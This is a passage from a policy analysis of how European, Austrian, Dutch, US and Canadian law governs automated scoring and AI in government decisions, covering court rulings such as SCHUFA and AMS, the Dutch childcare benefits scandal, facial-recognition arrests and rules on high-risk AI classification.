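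The Court held that the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Software alone had produced the score, so the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. The score significantly affected OQ because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". On this reasoning, a bank employee's signature on the refusal would not take the score outside Article 22.

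The Court treated the score itself as the decision mainly to prevent circumvention. If a score were only a preparatory act, two companies could divide a decision between them, and the rules on automated decisions might bind neither. As a result, SCHUFA may not produce such a score unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorised the scoring. They had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

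The ruling depends on how lenders behave, as a comment in Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. If one bank refuses everyone below a cut-off and another reads each applicant's bank statements before deciding, the same score would be a decision for the first bank and only information for the second. The credit agency has to obey the prohibition but might not know how each customer uses its scores.

### What the test leaves open for agencies

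A public agency often both produces the score and takes the final decision. This narrows the gap in protection that worried the Court, because the agency has both the applicant's file and the model. An agency could argue that the judgment does not apply within a single organisation, because it refers to a situation with three parties. But Article 22 does not specify the number of organisations, and an agency could divide a decision between two departments as easily as two companies could divide it between themselves.

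It is also unclear how strongly an official must rely on a score. "Almost all cases" was enough in SCHUFA, but the Court did not say that a lower share would fail. If officials refuse 97% of the applicants whom software marks as unsuitable, the test is probably met, unless they would have refused the same people without the software. At 60%, lawyers could argue either way. German courts have since had to address this threshold. The Bavarian Data Protection Commissioner (2025) lists a July 2025 order from Munich's Higher Regional Court on when creating a credit score counts as an automated decision.

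### Austria's jobseeker categories

The Austrian courts had to apply the test to a public agency almost immediately. From 2016 the public employment service, AMS, developed the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS). The system used facts such as age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties and career history to estimate a jobseeker's chance of being employed for a certain number of days within a set period. It then sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low chances.

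AMS wanted to give most of its support to the medium group, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. People in the low group could still use 90 to 95% of the support measures but not expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. An adviser was supposed to discuss the result with the jobseeker and make the final choice of group.

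Doris Allhutter and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, examined a published version of the model. Being a woman lowered the estimate, and care duties lowered it further, but only for women. AMS defended this as an accurate description of a labour market in which women had worse chances. A lower estimate could help a woman if it moved her from the high group to the medium one, where support was greatest, but if it moved her from medium to low, she could lose training that might have improved her chances. An adviser who confirmed that the estimate was accurate would not have prevented this harm, because it came from the rule about who got the training.

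In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned AMAS from the start of 2021 unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. One of its concerns was that advisers with short appointments would routinely accept the category the computer assigned. A federal court lifted the ban that December because the advisers made the final decisions.

Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that ruling. It held that AMAS could be an automated decision even though advisers had the last word, just as SCHUFA's score could be one even though the lender had the last word. The court gave no weight to the fact that AMS both produced and used the score, so the argument about three parties failed in Austria. It accepted that training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely *exclusively* on AMAS. But the score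 could still be decisive, and the lower court had not established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it.

The calculation's lawfulness depended on that missing fact. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof found that the employment service's statute gave a clear enough basis for ordinary processing of jobseekers' data, including health data, but saw nothing in it that would authorise an automated decision. The calculation was therefore lawful if advisers treated it as one piece of information, and probably unlawful if it largely determined the jobseeker's group.

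On 1 September 2025 the federal court ruled for AMS again, this time after examining how advisers were meant to use the score. PPC Land reports that advisers had to interview each jobseeker before choosing a category, could see an explanation of the score, and were allowed, and sometimes required, to depart from it. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and AMS monitored these corrections so it could intervene if advisers simply accepted the results. The data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, but the court saw no sign that these advisers would treat AMAS as decisive.

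These safeguards are sensible, and most match the conditions for meaningful review, but they mainly concern what advisers were allowed and told to do. The SCHUFA judgment relied on what lenders actually did with low scores. The closest equivalent here would be a count of how often advisers changed a category, ideally from medium to high or from low to medium. A pilot began at the end of 2018, but the compulsory national launch never took place, so nobody could observe advisers using AMAS as part of their ordinary workload. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* by Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) also treats transparency and procedural fairness as rights at risk in the AMS case, and a count of overrides would not settle those concerns.

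AMS won the case only after it had deleted everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, which destroyed almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million. According to VOL.AT, AMS head Johannes Kopf said the service would not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead of the old regression calculations. The court allowed no ordinary appeal, although Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

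In June 2026, after the system had ended, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) repeated the legal test in a dispute about access to information on a credit score, citing its AMS ruling. Austrian agencies can therefore still use scores without special legislation, as long as officials do not let the scores largely determine the outcome.

### Choosing who reaches a human

SCHUFA and AMS both concerned scores about people whose cases a human would later decide. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale analysed what they call multi-stage profiling, in which a case passes through several automated and human steps. Writing two years before the SCHUFA judgment, they identified five complications for Article 22.

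Software may decide alone for some people even if officials review most cases. Suppose a housing office automatically rejects the 5% of applicants with the lowest scores and has officials study the rest. An inspector who looks at the office as a whole will find thorough human review in 95% of cases. The applicants rejected automatically had none, so the inspector has to check how each person's application was handled.

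Software used early in the process can also rule out results that a human might have chosen. If it cuts 300 job applications to a shortlist of 20, a manager can read all 20 carefully and choose freely among them, but she cannot hire any of the other 280 applicants. Binns and Veale warn that focusing on the last step can distract from the importance of earlier ones.

It is also hard to locate the decision in such a process. It could be the score, the cut-off, the transfer to an official or the final letter. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the score can itself be a decision if later steps depend strongly on it. The judgment does much less to settle whether an effect is significant because of what could happen to a person or only because of what does happen. For example, software that might have sent a family to a fraud team, but let its application through, has not harmed that family, although the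 family went through the same process as the families it did send.

Binns and Veale doubted that courts and regulators could interpret Article 22 clearly, fairly and consistently for many realistic systems. This is hardest when software selects people for inspection, because every decision made after the selection can be correct.

Suppose an agency has 50,000 files, half from group A and half from group B, with equal rates of violations in both groups. It uses a score to select 800 files from group A and 200 from group B for human inspection. The inspectors decide every case correctly and find violations in 10% of the files from each group, so group A gets 80 penalties and group B gets 20. Someone in group A is four times as likely to be penalised as someone in group B, even though the groups break the rules equally often and humans made every final decision correctly.

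If 5% of the people in each group broke the rules, there were 1,250 violators in each. The agency caught 6.4% of those in group A and 1.6% of those in group B. It also inspected 720 people in group A who had done nothing wrong, compared with 180 in group B.

None of the 100 penalised people has a strong appeal on the facts, because each broke the rules. Better inspectors would not help either. An auditor who compared inspection results might also miss the problem, since inspectors found violations in 10% of the files they inspected from each group. The auditor would have to compare the groups before selection, but the agency may not know who belongs to which group or how many violations it has missed.

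The imbalance can also reinforce itself. If the agency trains next year's score on this year's results and counts every file it did not inspect as clean, group A will seem to have a violation rate of 0.32% and group B a rate of 0.08%. That difference can lead the new score to select even more of group A for inspection.

The agency has a reasonable defence of scoring itself. It can inspect only 2% of its files, and choosing them at random would waste more inspections on honest people. In this example, inspectors would find violations in 5% of randomly chosen files, half the rate among files chosen by score. If the agency used 200 of its 1,000 inspections for random files, it would find about ten fewer violations but get an unbiased estimate of the violation rate in each group. With samples this small, it might need several years to detect a modest difference between groups.

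Article 22 covers this system only if a court treats the selection as a decision. The score led to a penalty in 10% of the files it selected, far from "almost all cases". But it led to an inspection of every selected file, and it guaranteed that the other 49,000 files would not lead to a penalty. A court would therefore have to decide whether an inspection is itself a significant effect. A five-minute check of a form probably is not, but a home visit or a stopped payment could well be.

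### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, being selected for a check on childcare benefits could ruin a family. The tax administration paid the benefits in advance and checked some claims later. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the administration introduced a risk classification model in 2013 that scored applications by how likely they were to contain mistakes or fraud. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official reviewed the applications with high scores but received no explanation for the scores.

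The official's review offered little protection because the rules were so strict. If a family received €12,000 in a year and could not prove that it had paid €400 of its own share of the childcare costs, the tax administration could reclaim the full €12,000. An official who applied this policy correctly might still have driven the family into debt over a small gap in its paperwork. If four in ten families had such a gap, a selected family would face a 40% risk of losing a year's benefit, while families outside the selection would face no such risk. The country's highest administrative court abandoned its strict reading of the law in October 2019.

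The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax administration had processed nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, including in the risk model. It found that in May 2018 the administration still held records of the dual nationality of about 1.4 million people. In December 2021 it fined the administration €2.75 million. The government had already resigned over the scandal in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry. By 2025 the state had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

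The model did not cause all of these cases. Some of the harm began before 2013, and human investigators selected many families themselves. In 2014, a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they used the same childminding agency. There is no reliable count of how many parents were selected by the model and how many by investigators or other methods. A ban on AI selection would not have changed the fraud team's approach. A rule against using nationality to select people for checks, combined with proportionate repayment, would have helped families however they came under suspicion.

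The authority could act on the way the administration processed nationality data without showing that software had taken a final decision. This makes ordinary data protection and discrimination law useful against bad selection. Those rules are easier to enforce when a model contains an obvious indicator such as nationality than when it uses an innocent-looking one, such as an address, that divides people in much the same way.

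### Facial recognition and the "sole basis" rule

Police use facial recognition to select one person from millions. The software compares an image from a crime scene with a database and returns people who look similar. Some laws and police policies allow officers to treat a match as a lead but not as the sole basis for an arrest. Washington State passed a law in 2020 that stops police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the evidence that US police need for an arrest. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, also requires additional, independently obtained evidence.

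Many departments have not followed such rules. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after matches without independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy. The newspaper counted at least eight known wrongful arrests across the country. That is a small number compared with the searches police run, but most departments publish too little to show how many other wrongful arrests there were.

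Some wrongful arrests happened even though police had a second piece of evidence. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. A facial recognition search had produced his photo, and police put it in a lineup for a security contractor, who picked him though she had seen the theft only on surveillance video. Three years later the same department arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The victim had identified her from an old photo that the software had found.

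A lineup held after a facial recognition match is weak evidence because the software has already picked out people who look like the offender. Suppose police search 2 million photos and the software wrongly matches one in 100,000. It will return about 20 innocent people. If a witness would pick such a lookalike half the time, lineups would still implicate about ten of them. If police instead check phone locations, and only one in 100 innocent people was near the scene, the expected number falls to 0.2. Either check would satisfy a rule that only forbids using a match as the sole basis, although the lineup does little to protect innocent people.

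Detroit's settlement with Williams in June 2024 deals with this weakness. Its police may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone, or on a match followed by a lineup, and they need independent evidence before putting the person in a lineup. In New York, police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a match and a victim's identification, and held him for more than two days, although he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described. The department's policy described a match as only a lead, and the victim's identification had supplied the second piece of evidence.

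Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of live facial recognition in public places. It has a similar rule for searches of recorded images, which are closer to the American cases, but the July 2026 amendments postponed that part of the Act until December 2027. Neither rule includes Detroit's language about lineups, so a court would have to decide whether the match is still the sole basis for a decision if a witness also picks out the lookalike the software found.

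Another approach is to regulate the search. Austria's data protection authority ruled in July 2026 that police had no sufficient legal basis for using facial recognition to compare a demonstrator's photo with their database, according to Krone's *Gesichtserkennung bei Klimademo war rechtswidrig*. The authority believes earlier similar searches also lacked one. It suggested safeguards such as limiting searches to certain crimes or urgent cases, and requiring approval from a court or independent body. The interior ministry says the software helps it find criminals and plans to appeal. If the authority's view prevails and parliament adopts its suggestions, a judge could consider whether a case justifies a search before the software gives police a suspect.

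## Rules triggered by AI's influence

Requiring judges to approve facial recognition searches would control one tool in one kind of case. The EU's AI Act, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum to US federal agencies, are broader. They apply to many kinds of government software, even when an official makes the final decision.

The European, Canadian and American rules require different amounts of influence before they apply. Suppose a housing office scores applicants out of 100, with up to 80 points from an officer's interview and up to 20 from software, and an applicant needs 60 to qualify. A woman who gets 50 points from the officer qualifies only if the software adds at least ten. The software's score therefore determines the outcome, although the officer awarded most of her points and signed the letter. The European and Canadian rules would very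 probably cover this software, but the American one might not.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk by default. For public agencies, the most important entry is software that evaluates whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or that grants, reduces, revokes or reclaims them. *Recital 58* explains that people who apply for such help typically depend on it and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authorities. The annex also lists software that ranks emergency calls or emergency patients, evaluates evidence in criminal investigations, predicts certain kinds of reoffending, or helps officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits.

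Restaurant licences, parking permits and ordinary tax assessments are not on the list, but a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, warns that biased tools for assessing permit and licence applications can effectively keep certain groups from using public services. The amendment lets agencies process sensitive data to look for this bias, under strict conditions, but does not require them to do so.

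A listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", according to the European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the provision. Article 6(3) then gives four conditions, any one of which is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
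- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. A tool that shows a manager which officers refuse unusually many applications could qualify.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating a file.

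None of these exemptions applies to a listed system that profiles people. Profiling has the same meaning as in the GDPR, so it includes predictions about a person's health, reliability or economic situation. If the housing office's software awards its 20 points by predicting who will fall behind with the rent, it is high-risk no matter how few points it controls. A model like the one in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal would probably be high-risk as well, even though an official reviewed the files it selected. But the profiling rule covers only listed systems, so a similar score used to choose which restaurant owners to inspect would normally remain outside the high-risk rules.

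### Who decides whether an exemption applies

The *provider*, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, judges whether the system qualifies for an exemption. An agency that builds its own tool is therefore a provider and makes this judgment about its own system. The provider must document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into use, show the documentation to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement but removed the field for a short summary of the provider's reasons. A journalist using the database will see which exemption a provider claims, but not why the provider thinks it applies.

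The system's classification depends on its *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A vendor could therefore be tempted to describe a scoring tool as a way to prepare files.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would not let a provider obtain an exemption "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). Human involvement could still help to show that a system performs only a narrow or preparatory task.

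The draft also covers providers that split a tool into harmless-looking parts. Suppose one program extracts an applicant's income, a second compares it with the limit, and a third puts the result in a summary for the officer. Each might look preparatory on its own. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that, under the draft, linked systems would be assessed together if their joint outputs materially influence a decision, unless the systems are truly separable. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) that this includes systems made up of AI agents.

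The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing the guidelines. It extended the consultation on the draft from 23 June to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post. In early September, the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described the text as a draft. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

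### Duties for agencies in the EU

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They can step in when needed but don't have to examine every case. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

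Article 26 requires the agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A public authority may not use a listed high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. It must also generally tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Someone who receives a refusal signed by an official would then know that software was involved, and could ask for an explanation under Article 86.

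Under Article 27, most public bodies must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment describes how and how often the agency will use the system, who may be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee it, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The agency must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but does not need its approval. Since the 2026 amendments, an agency can refer to its data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where the two overlap. This saves work, but a data protection assessment may contain little about matters such as what happens to a family that waits nine months for a home.

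If a system qualifies for an exemption under Article 6(3), none of these duties for high-risk systems applies to it. The provider's classification therefore determines whether the agency has to carry out all of them or none.

The rules for Annex III systems, including Articles 6, 14, 26 and 27, apply from 2 December 2027. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to an update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The later deadline of 2 August 2030 for older public-sector systems can also cover new purchases. If a vendor sold the first copy of a model in November 2027, an agency could buy the same model, unchanged, in 2029 and still use that deadline.

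### The US "principal basis" test

M-25-21 comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and operations. It took effect on 3 April 2025, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025). M-25-21 does not cover Nevada's appeals system or Michigan's case reading tool because states run them.

The memorandum applies its strictest rules to "high-impact AI", defined as AI whose "output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety (quoted in Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does, not what it says*). A system can meet this definition even with human oversight. Because a decision can have more than one principal basis, the software need only be one of the main reasons for it, but that is still a higher standard than material influence. An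 agency could argue that 20 points out of 100 are not a principal basis, even though they settled the woman's case.

Agencies decide which of their systems meet the definition. The memorandum lists purposes presumed to be high-impact, including decisions on requests for critical federal benefits and services, but an agency can conclude that a particular system used for one of them does not meet the definition. In practice, the outcome therefore depends partly on how the agency describes its officials' use of the output.

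Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor its performance and give people meaningful opportunities to intervene. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes these duties as consistent with the Biden administration's memorandum M-24-10. Agencies must also train the staff who use the AI and, where appropriate, offer affected people human review and a chance to appeal. They had a year to document that they had put these practices in place.

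An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its Chief AI Officer grants a waiver. To grant one, the officer must conclude that a requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must publish the waiver and report it to OMB, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Limited pilots can also be exempt if the officer certifies them.

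The officer who grants waivers also has to encourage AI use. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates", although it also makes them responsible for reducing the risks of higher-impact AI. Combining these roles is useful because an officer who knows how a project works can spot a requirement that makes no sense for it. But a skeptical outsider would be better placed to refuse a waiver when the agency has already spent millions on the tool. The Federation of American Scientists warns of fragmented governance across the federal government and uneven protection for the people AI affects most.

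### Canada's four impact levels

The Canadian directive has the broadest trigger of the three. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software and statistical models that departments use for an administrative decision "or a related assessment" about a client. The quoted phrase extends coverage to scores and categories that an official only considers when making a decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that a system is covered if it makes or supports decisions at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision.

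The directive applies whether or not the software counts as AI. It would cover a Canadian version of Robodebt, whereas the AI Act and M-25-21 exclude software that only follows rules written by people. The immigration department's statement that Chinook contains no AI therefore would not exempt that tool from the directive. The department could still argue that a tool that only displays information doesn't assess anyone.

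The current version dates from June 2025. It covers federal departments but not provinces or cities, and it leaves out systems in test environments. Some federal bodies have also been outside its scope. Before the revision, the Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed excluding fewer of them.

A senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before the system goes into use. The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score places the system at one of four levels. The likely effects on people are small, brief and reversible at level I, moderate at level II, high and difficult to reverse at level III, and very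 high and irreversible at level IV.

At levels I and II, which could include renewing a fishing permit, software may make the final decision without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, which could include deciding whether to deport someone, a human must make the final decision, and people must also be involved at defined points earlier in the process. Canada thus regulates software's influence at every level but bans software from making the final decision only where mistakes would do the most harm.

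Other duties grow with the level. Departments need an outside expert review for systems at level II or above, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. A level IV system needs specific authority from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, according to the Government of Canada's draft guide *How should I implement an Automated Decision System*.

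This design addresses a loophole in the EU's ban on solely automated decisions, which lets an agency escape the safeguards by adding a human signature. A Canadian department has less to gain from a token signature, because the directive still applies after the official signs. But the signature at levels III and IV can still be a formality, and the level depends on the department's own answers.

A further difficulty is that safeguards can lower a system's level. Level III starts just above 50% of the possible risk score, but a department that earns at least 80% of the available points for its answers about safeguards gets a 15% deduction from its risk score. A system that scores 58% would drop to about 49%, or level II, and the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision. Some deduction is reasonable because good data and proper testing prevent mistakes. But they do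 not make mistakes easier to reverse, and reversibility is one of the main differences between the two levels.

### Three tools under the three rules

Suppose a national housing agency uses three AI tools. The first sorts applicants' uploaded documents into payslips, leases and medical letters. The second uses personal data to predict how likely an applicant is to qualify for support, and an officer sees the prediction before deciding. The third uses personal data to rank approved applicants by predicted need, and they get homes in that order.

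| Tool | EU AI Act | M-25-21 | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sorter | Probably exempt as a narrow procedural task, but the provider must document and register it | Probably not high-impact, because a label is not a principal basis for the decision | Probably not covered, because it labels documents and does not assess the client |
| Eligibility score | High-risk, with no exemption because it profiles people | Presumed high-impact, unless the agency shows that the score is not a principal basis | Covered, and a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV |
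| Tool that orders the waiting list | Unclear for housing, but high-risk if ranking counts as granting the service | Probably high-impact, because the ranking largely determines who gets a home and when | Covered as a related assessment, with duties that depend on the harm from waiting |

The document sorter's errors can become more serious without any change to its code. If it labels a blurred lease as "other" and an officer finds the lease a minute later, the error does little harm. But if the agency connects the sorter to a program that closes every application without a lease, the same error ends the case. All three rules should then cover the combined system, and the agency should reconsider how it originally classified the sorter.

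The housing waiting list is the hardest case for the AI Act. In practice, the ranking decides who gets a home. If 1,000 families are waiting and 100 homes become available each year, the family in 900th place will wait about nine years. But every family on the list is already eligible, so the agency could say that the tool neither evaluates eligibility nor refuses anything. The Act names emergency patient triage, and it would be sensible for the final guidelines to be as clear about housing. A tool that only determines whether an officer reads a file on Tuesday or Thursday matters much less, even though it also orders a list.

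The Canadian directive avoids this argument because it applies to any assessment of a client. M-25-21 might cover the housing ranking more easily than the AI Act, since its test is the effect on people's rights and access to services, and the use need not appear on a closed list. Neither trigger is wider in every case, because the AI Act covers a small but decisive score for a housing benefit, which M-25-21 may miss, while M-25-21 can cover a licensing system that Annex III leaves out.

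### When agencies classify their own tools

The main objection to all three rules is that the organisation that wants to use or sell a tool is the first to judge how much it influences decisions. Calling that influence minor avoids months of testing and paperwork, and people outside the organisation may not notice. An official who honestly believes her staff think for themselves may also underestimate the tool's influence, since people can follow a system's advice more than they realise.

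Some evidence suggests that few systems are covered when organizations classify their own. California required state agencies to report their high-risk automated systems, and at first they reported none. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of hiring software that substantially assists or replaces their discretion. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer that decides its software isn't covered has no audit to publish. These were mostly private firms, but a public agency that classifies a tool as minor can also leave outsiders unable to tell whether it complied.

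The AI Act has the strongest outside check. Market surveillance authorities can demand the provider's assessment and penalise misclassification, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The threat of a fine is weaker for an agency that builds its own tools, because each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined. Canada relies more on publication and expert review. Outsiders can read and dispute a department's answers, but only if the department accepted that the directive applied. Under M-25-21, the main checks are inside the executive branch.

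One remedy would be a broader trigger, such as any AI that staff use while working on a case. Defenders of the current rules reply that this would burden harmless software. Recital 58 of the AI Act warns against hampering innovation in public administration, and the compliance company Modulos quotes the Commission's draft guidelines on avoiding "unnecessary regulatory burdens". The burden could harm applicants too. If an agency has 200 AI tools and 2,000 staff hours for assessments, it can spend ten hours on each, which is wasted on a spell-checker and far too little for an eligibility score. If only ten of the tools affect outcomes and the agency can identify them correctly, it can spend 200 hours on each of those.

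This is a good argument against giving every tool the full set of duties, but not against requiring agencies to declare every tool. An agency could spend half an hour on a public entry for each one, stating what it does, who sees its output and why the agency considers it minor. The 200 entries would take 100 hours, leaving 190 hours for each of the ten important tools. An outside auditor could then check a random sample of the tools the agency called minor. Canada's graduated levels follow similar logic, although its directive does not require a public entry for tools a department considers out of scope.

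The auditor could also measure influence directly. Suppose officers decide 2,000 similar applications, and the agency randomly hides the software's score in half of them. If officers refuse 300 applicants when they can see the score and 220 when they can't, the score probably caused about 80 refusals. The agency would then find it difficult to argue that the score does not materially influence the outcome. The test would not show whether those refusals were right. It could also miss some influence, because a score that caused 40 wrongful refusals and prevented 40 others would leave the total unchanged. The auditor would therefore need to compare results for different groups and have independent officers decide some of the files again.

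## Human-review and job-protection laws in US states

Several US states have passed or debated laws that require a human to review what their agencies' software recommends. Public-employee unions have helped shape the debate in New York and California. New York also adopted a rule that limits the tasks an agency may move from its staff to AI.

### California's count of zero

California began with a 2023 law that requires the California Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop or buy. For the first list, the department asked 204 agencies, and none of the 198 that replied declared a high-risk system, according to its *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

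The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), published in June, lists six such systems in use. Three assess prisoners or people on parole, two help the state university run remote exams and detect AI-written coursework, and one checks unemployment claims for fraud. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the state had failed to declare some of them the year before.

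The prison service's California Static Risk Assessment uses facts such as age, gender and criminal record to score people from 1 to 5 for the risk of a felony arrest within three years of release on parole. The service excludes anyone who scores 5 from its community re-entry programmes. Staff cannot change an automated score, and a person who disputes it must appeal to the county that reported the criminal record.

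The law's definition gave agencies several grounds for reporting that they had no covered systems. A system counts only if it uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation. The output must also assist or replace a discretionary decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. An agency could argue that a score that automatically excludes someone involves no discretion, even though the person has no chance of a different result. It could also argue that a long written summary is not a simplified output.

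The definition names housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The word "including" suggests that these are examples, but the department notes that they omit areas such as tax. An official who read the list as complete could exclude a tax agency's fraud score.

The department's checks may also have lowered the numbers. The department asks whether staff used a simple output to make an immediate decision, or a more complex output as part of a fuller review. This implies a narrower test than the statute, which covers systems that merely assist a decision, and is closer to the "principal basis" test in the federal memorandum M-25-21.

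For the 2026 report, the department interviewed agencies that had declared a high-risk system, and six then decided that theirs did not qualify. Some may have been right, since a cautious official might declare a harmless tool. But these interviews could only remove systems from the list. An agency that had declared nothing could add a system later only if it chose to.

The annual reports are due to end in 2029. SB 719 began as a bill to continue them but became a law about connected cars (CalMatters, *SB 719*, 2026).

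### What SB 1248 would have allowed

Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1248 in February 2026 to regulate automated systems that state agencies use for benefits, services and professional licences. He said applications for food aid and health cover could take weeks or months. He wanted software to approve applications that clearly met the rules, so that caseworkers could concentrate on difficult cases.

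Under clause (a) of the bill, as reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1248* (2026), an agency could use software to "inform" its decisions but could not substitute the output for human judgment. Under clause (b), the output could be only one of the factors an official considered. Neither clause set a minimum weight for the other factors, so an official who followed the output every time, after glancing at the applicant's letter, could claim to have considered two factors.

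Clause (b) also let software check whether an application met minimum eligibility thresholds that the agency had set in advance. Many cases depend on a single threshold. If a benefit has an income limit of $2,000 a month and the software calculates an income of $2,100, that check may settle the case regardless of the other facts, even though the same clause allowed the output to be only one factor in the decision.

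Clauses (c) and (d) gave that applicant some protection. An agency could not refuse a benefit or licence solely because of an output, unless federal or state law expressly allowed it. A human also had to review any output that suggested refusal before the agency acted on it. The review requirement would have been easier to enforce, because access logs can show that nobody opened a file, while an official can always avoid the first rule by adding a second reason to a refusal.

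It is less clear whether software could have approved a claim alone, which was much of the reason for the bill. Clause (d) required human review only for adverse outputs. But clause (a) protected human judgment in every decision, and clause (g) required an employee or another authorised person to verify any output that might materially affect service levels, which could easily include an approval. An agency that read clause (g) strictly would have had to check every approval, so its caseworkers would have saved little time.

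Under clause (g), agencies also had to monitor their systems for bias and require that applications contain all mandatory fields. The rule about fields is strange to include under accuracy and non-discrimination. A woman who left a violent partner and has a protected address, for example, might fail it because she needs an exception.

The other clauses dealt mostly with records and data:

- Clause (e) prohibited staff from presenting work that software alone had produced as their own. This could have applied to an official who signed a refusal letter written by a language model.
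- Clause (f) required a way to "document or disclose" the system's use when it was material to a decision. A note in the file might have been enough, without telling the applicant.
- Clause (h) restricted the entry of protected personal information into these systems.
- Clause (i) required periodic quality checks of all outputs or a representative sample.

In an analysis of *SB 1248* (2026), a consultant for the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee asked whether agencies would have to inform the individual under clause (f) and what would count as an adequate review. The consultant also noted that the bill did not specify how it would be enforced.

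### "In the loop" or "in command"

Several unions opposed SB 1248 even though it required human review. A labour coalition wrote in a letter, quoted in the committee analysis, that state workers "cannot just be 'in the loop,' they must be 'in command.'"

The coalition said employees might have to answer for results from systems that they did not design or buy and could not meaningfully audit. It wanted a clear process for human review, and it wanted workers to be "in command" of tools that affect their work, though the quoted passage doesn't define that phrase. It also objected that the bill required human review only for adverse decisions, because other decisions can matter just as much.

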